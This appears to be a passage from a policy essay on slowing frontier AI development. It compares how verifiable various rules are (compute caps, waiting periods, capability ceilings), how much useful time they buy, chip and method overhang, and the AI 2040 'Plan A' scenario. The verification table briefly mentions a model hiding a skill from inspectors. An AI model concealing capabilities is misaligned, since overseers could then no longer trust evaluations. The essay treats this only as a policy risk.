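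The critic's other main objection is surveillance. In the standard version of the plan, governments could read most of what passes between people and AI systems, and could easily drop their promise not to store some of it. The author replies that the plan would still work if it allowed much more private use, and that the alternatives would be worse for privacy. The hash-based design reduces the problem because inspectors normally don't see the plain text. But a government that controls its country's taps could redesign them, and a foreign inspector would have little reason to object.

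### Access needed and violations missed

The table orders the lines by how much access is needed to check them, from least to most. It is a rough judgment and assumes that a government is checking its own companies with embedded auditors. If rival states were checking each other, larger violations could go unseen in every row, and records of how people use a model would help very little.

| Line | Evidence | Access needed | Violation that could go unseen |
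|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap of 10^27 FLOP | Chip register, power use, logs of large jobs | Low | Small: a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need 32 years to reach the cap |
| Training cap of 10^24 FLOP | The same, plus a search for small clusters | Low at each site, but at very many sites | Moderate: the same cluster could do about 30 times the cap in a year |
| Capability ceiling or speed limit | Every model, including unreleased ones | Medium | Large: a whole undeclared model, or a skill that a model hides |
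| Cap on research compute | Every chip-hour, matched to customers and projects | High | Moderate: tens of thousands of chips in a company with a million |
| Waiting period, age rule, capability limit on research models, or token cap | What each model did, and for whom | Very high | Large: many small uses that look like ordinary work |
| Limit on assessed risk | All of the above, plus safeguards, incidents and private talks with staff | Highest | Very large: a risk ten times the estimate, with every record accurate |

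## What each line does to the pace of progress

A rule can gain very little useful time even if companies obey it perfectly. Six extra months help safety researchers more just before AI becomes dangerous than they would several years earlier, because researchers can learn more from stronger models and use them for more of the work. The value of a line therefore depends on both how much time it gains and how capable AI is during that time.

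### Early time and late time

Suppose AI has four stages left before it becomes dangerous, and each stage takes a year of work at today's speed of research. The model that comes out of each stage doubles that speed. Without any rule, the stages take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. In this invented example, some of the rules from earlier sections would have these effects:

| Rule | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Total |
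|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Six-month pause at the start | 18 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 28.5 |
| Research compute cap that halves the pace | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 45 |
| 75-day waiting period | 12 | 7.25 | 4.25 | 2.75 | 26.25 |
| Nine-month minimum age | 12 | 10.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 33 |

The compute cap adds 22.5 months, but more than half of that is in stage 1, when AI is weakest, and only six weeks are in stage 4. The nine-month rule adds no time in stage 1 because there is no new model to hold back yet. By stage 4, the company is doing its research with models one or two generations old, and the stage takes three times as long as it would without a rule.

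The AI Futures Project found the same pattern with a much more detailed model. It assumed that the compute shares start at Automated Coder and leave companies an effective 10% of their compute for capabilities. Under those assumptions, most of the time gained comes at relatively low capability levels. The nine-month rule allows faster progress than the compute shares do at those levels and slower progress at higher ones.

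The nine-month rule has this advantage only if AI greatly speeds up AI research. If each new model in the example made research only 10% faster, the rule would gain about two and a half months in total, while the compute cap would gain three and a half years. If the cap is a fixed amount rather than a share, it also becomes tighter over time relative to what companies would otherwise have used, so more of the time it gains comes later.

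Amodei's waiting period adds a little delay at every stage after the first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated it with the AI Futures Project's latest model. In the simulations, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days, less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. Between the two results, each extra day of waiting adds about two days of delay. If that relationship held for longer waits, a one-year delay would take a wait of roughly six months.

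A capability ceiling does not slow progress until AI reaches the ceiling, where it could in principle stop progress indefinitely. Its value therefore depends on where lawmakers set it and how long they can enforce it. A fixed cap on training compute does not stop progress as completely, because permitted models keep improving as methods improve.

### Overhang

Time gained under a restriction can partly disappear when the restriction ends. Calero explains this with a six-month ban on training runs above a certain capability:

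1. During the ban, chip makers go on improving their chips, so a training run of any given size gets cheaper.
2. Researchers go on finding better methods, so a given capability takes less compute.
3. When the ban ends, a company can buy a larger run than before with the same money, and each FLOP does more.
4. Because the run now promises a bigger improvement, investors are willing to pay for an even larger one.
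5. Capability rises faster than it would have without the ban until companies have used up the overhang.

If better methods cut the compute needed 3-fold a year and chips improve 1.4-fold a year, a fixed budget buys about twice as much effective training after six months and about 1,300 times as much after five years. Calero doesn't expect capability to fully catch up to where it would have been, but the rapid catching up may come at a bad time.

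A large overhang also makes a restriction harder to enforce. More companies and countries can afford to break it, and each has more to gain by doing so. Regulators then have to relax the restriction or address the causes of the overhang, for instance by stopping the construction of chip factories or restricting research. Calero thinks either would be very costly.

Several things could keep the overhang smaller. Chip makers learn by producing in volume, so if a five-year restriction reduced demand for AI chips, chips would improve more slowly, though a six-month restriction would make no difference. A slowdown also uses up some of the overhang because it lets capability rise. And if AI progress eventually levels off by itself, a restriction that lasted until then would leave little overhang when it ended.

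Calero adds that the industry is short of compute, so unused capacity may not build up at all. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if serving customers uses every chip freed from training, demand stays high, chips keep improving, and a company can move those chips back to training on the day the rule ends.

The rules also differ in what builds up while they are in force. A capability ceiling or a training cap lets both chips and methods accumulate. A cap on research compute slows the search for methods, so its overhang is mostly chips. When a nine-month rule ends, the company already has several finished models that it can immediately put to work as researchers.

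### Short pauses and critical windows

Calero's main objection to short pauses depends on what he calls a critical window, a range of capability in which preparation does the most good but AI is not yet very dangerous. For the risk of misaligned AI, the window is probably when models are similar enough to dangerous ones for experiments on them to be informative, and good enough to help with the research. For unemployment, it may be when the first job losses make voters willing to pay for a remedy.

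Suppose AI would take 12 months to cross such a window, and a six-month pause comes two years before it. With no catch-up, AI enters and leaves the window six months late, so the window still lasts 12 months. If AI makes up four of the lost months, two of them inside the window, the pause shortens the window to ten months. The further away the window is, the more of the overhang is used up before AI reaches it, and the closer the pause's effect on the window's length gets to zero. By contrast, a rule that halved the pace from just before the window until its end would stretch it to 24 months.

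This is a strong argument against the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, at least as a way to gain research time. It is weaker against early pauses in general, because governments could use the time to register chips, train auditors and pass laws, none of which requires a more capable model. Companies could also improve their security. Staying longer inside the window is also risky, because it gives thieves more time to steal a powerful model and leaves more time for misuse.

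Calero himself says a pause could be right if harm increases very suddenly at some level of capability, if preparation is nearly as useful early as late, if nothing warns people that danger is close, or if preparation takes so long that slow progress would not leave enough time. He also thinks the best policy may combine slowing and pausing. Developers would slow down on the way into a window, pause there for a while, and then let capability rise slowly when further research at that level stops being useful.

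### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* works this idea out in detail. It combines several lines into one sequence, which the authors call Plan A, and delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040:

1. At the end of the 2020s, the United States and China agree to halt the training of more capable models while they locate each other's chips.
2. In the early 2030s, training resumes under what the authors call total research transparency. Companies publish how they train their models and what research they do, though customers' conversations stay private. Both governments raise a common capability ceiling at the same rate.
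3. In the mid-2030s, development stops at AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. Companies keep these systems in secured data centres and have them work on making AI safe.
4. Superintelligence follows only when that work has succeeded. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, write that the pause may continue indefinitely if it does not.

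The plan puts its long pause at the highest level of AI capability that its authors think people can control. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could solve it in a few years.

The authors don't want to stop earlier and wait for decades, because they expect the deal to fail eventually. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The authors also estimate that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Cheaper hardware and better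 methods would eventually make even small clusters dangerous.

The plan's authors think it is unlikely to happen. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they individually give it a 3 to 15% chance, and estimate a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Rodriguez and Cox report 5 to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the world follows the plan.

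Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. That is a fair criticism of a forecast, but Plan A is meant as a recommendation. Even so, a 48% failure rate is a problem, because the plan needs the deal to last about ten years.

### Published research and cheaper methods

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that the publication rule, which is meant to slow research by removing the reward for it, would speed it up. Most advances in AI, he writes, came from people who gave their ideas away, as Google did when it published the transformer. If thousands of researchers can read everything the leading companies discover, one of them may find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. He would restrict the knowledge to people with security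 clearances, but would prefer to close the companies altogether.

One of the scenario's authors replies that such secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another commenter estimates that 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of compute, and a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* notes that sudden low-compute breakthroughs have been rare. These are good reasons not to expect such a breakthrough in any particular year, but they are weaker over a decade in which everyone can build on everyone else's work.

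The incentive may also be weaker than the scenario assumes. Researchers like to publish, and companies once had to let them in order to recruit them. A participant in the discussion reports that Romeo, a co-author, conceded in an interview that regulators have to slow progress in methods because transparency alone won't.

Those regulators might be slow. A sceptic imagines an Indian company that publishes a harmless-looking paper about a training dataset. Academics notice that the company's model has become subtly smarter, but European and American companies copy the technique before the American regulator has discussed it with its Indian counterpart. The sceptic doubts that governments could slow progress more than twofold this way.

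### If the deal breaks

A failed deal could leave the world worse off than no deal at all. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates how fast an intelligence explosion would then be. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so

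speed-up = 5^(log10 of the growth in compute)

That gives a factor of 25 in 2033 and about 600 in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also immediately use every published method that regulators had banned.

The formula is the same as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7, close to the upper end of the plausible range for research compute. With an exponent of one third, 10,000 times the compute would make the explosion about 22 times as fast, so an explosion in 2040 would take 17 days, still far too fast for governments to manage.

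Plan A proposes making the new compute easy to destroy by putting America's data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China's in Canada. Forethought doubts that either government would destroy the other's data centres. If China caught the United States cheating, it would have to choose between an attack that left both countries without most of their AI and a race with its own AI intact. The United States might also have copied its best models to somewhere safe by then.

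Forethought leans towards the opposite order, which is to stop building chips and chip factories first and let capability rise slowly through better software. This would leave less compute for anyone to misuse, and governments could still add chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy them. But software progress has its own dangers, because secret projects can get leaked ideas more easily than data centres. Small, efficient models may also reason in ways that people can't read, while developers with plenty of compute can run larger ones that reason in plain text.

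How bad this is depends on what would have happened without a deal. Forethought points out that if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster changes little. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and the risk was only 10%, the extra chips could create the danger the deal was meant to avoid.

### When to start

The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by about Automated Coder, the point at which companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think aggressive pacing today would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. They all want to start with a moderate version, such as a 5 to 20% minimum for safety research, to learn how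 to run one.

Starting early gains more time, but most of it is the less valuable kind. In the four-stage example, a cap that halves the pace gains 22.5 months if it starts immediately and 4.5 months if it starts after stage 2. A country that worries about rivals also gives up much less by starting later.

A government that waits until Automated Coder to act also takes risks. It may change its mind before then, or experts may still be arguing about whether AI has reached that milestone when more dangerous abilities appear. The definition makes this disagreement likely because it depends on what companies would do if they had to choose, which no company will publish.

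A trigger based on measurements would leave less room for argument. Calero suggests tracking how much AI speeds up research, what share of their compute companies use to run AI internally, and how quickly scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise. Because governments are slow, a slowdown could start automatically when a measurement passes a set level. Or officials could publish a schedule in advance that would apply unless someone overrode it.

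The trigger level would be hard to choose. If it were set at a doubling in the speed of AI progress, METR's estimates would leave it unclear whether Anthropic had already reached it. A milder rule with a lower trigger would do less damage if it were triggered by mistake. Calero sees a political case for starting with a weak rule and tightening it as evidence comes in. Calero also sees a case against this, because a government with the power to slow AI may use it when another policy would work better.

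### How much time rivals allow

A country that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its rivals need to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead over China is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. On these estimates, the United States could gain at most about a year by itself.

In the four-stage example, a nine-month rule delays the last stage by 10.5 months, which roughly fits within a year. Halving the pace from the start delays it by 22.5 months, which does not fit unless China slows down too. This comparison is a little too pessimistic, since Chinese companies would have less to copy at every stage if the American frontier moved more slowly.

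Racing to build a superhuman model could also help China get the same model sooner, because American companies are far from being able to protect their models against a determined government. If they slowed their research and worked hard on security, the United States might have a larger lead at the capability levels where a lead matters most. The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it, but this seems optimistic about how quickly a government would notice.

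An agreement with China permanently reduces America's lead. Under Plan A, all research is public, and China's computing power rises from about a tenth of America's to more than half. Forethought worries that if the deal then collapsed, China might win the race and its leader could rule the world. The smaller lead is also why China might sign, since it is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position.

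### Stopping, slowing or carrying on

The MIRI researchers want to stop early because nobody knows which training run will produce an AI that people can't control. They expect harm to come suddenly and with little warning, and they think making AI safe may take decades. Calero accepts a pause under almost exactly these conditions, so his argument about critical windows doesn't really count against their position. They would also restrict research into better methods, which would reduce the overhang.

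A commenter on AI 2040 who prefers a long stop would go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild them and train frontier models again, so if a deal failed, diplomats would have time to revive it before the race could restart. He also hopes that relations between the great powers would improve over a century, as they have between France and Germany. A co-author replies that this may be as good as Plan A or better, but he worries most that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give a much bigger advantage in a world that had destroyed its other chips.

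Amodei thinks the probability of an AI disaster isn't fixed and depends on how companies train, test and guard their models. On this view, extra time is valuable but a stop isn't necessary. In a passage that Common Dreams quotes, he gives three reasons not to stop: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Casar replied the same day that the law must ban AI too powerful for people to control.

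They disagree mostly about the third reason. If Amodei is right that companies can learn to control each new model in a few extra months, slowing is clearly better than stopping, because it builds less overhang and gives researchers better models to study. If he is wrong, a slower pace leads to the same disaster a year or two later. His proposal is much weaker than his argument, since a 60-day wait would gain only about four months.

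People who oppose any slowdown point to the benefits it would delay. If AI would cure a disease in 2032, a three-year delay means three more years of deaths from it. Astral Codex Ten, which supports Plan A, accepts that opposing new technology has usually been a terrible bet, and that delay leaves people exposed for longer to pandemics and nuclear war that advanced AI might help prevent. But it argues that the slow path would still be extremely fast. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in one year in the early 2030s, a cure for cancer that an optimist might expect in 2050 arrives in 2035, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

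This reply works only if AI is about to become as powerful as the AI Futures Project expects. Astral Codex Ten says that none of this matters much either way if AI produces only a few useful innovations in the 2040s, but halting all frontier training in two countries would be very expensive if the danger turned out to be imaginary. People who aren't sure how powerful AI will soon become have a reason to prefer a nine-month rule, which has little downside if new models hardly speed up research.
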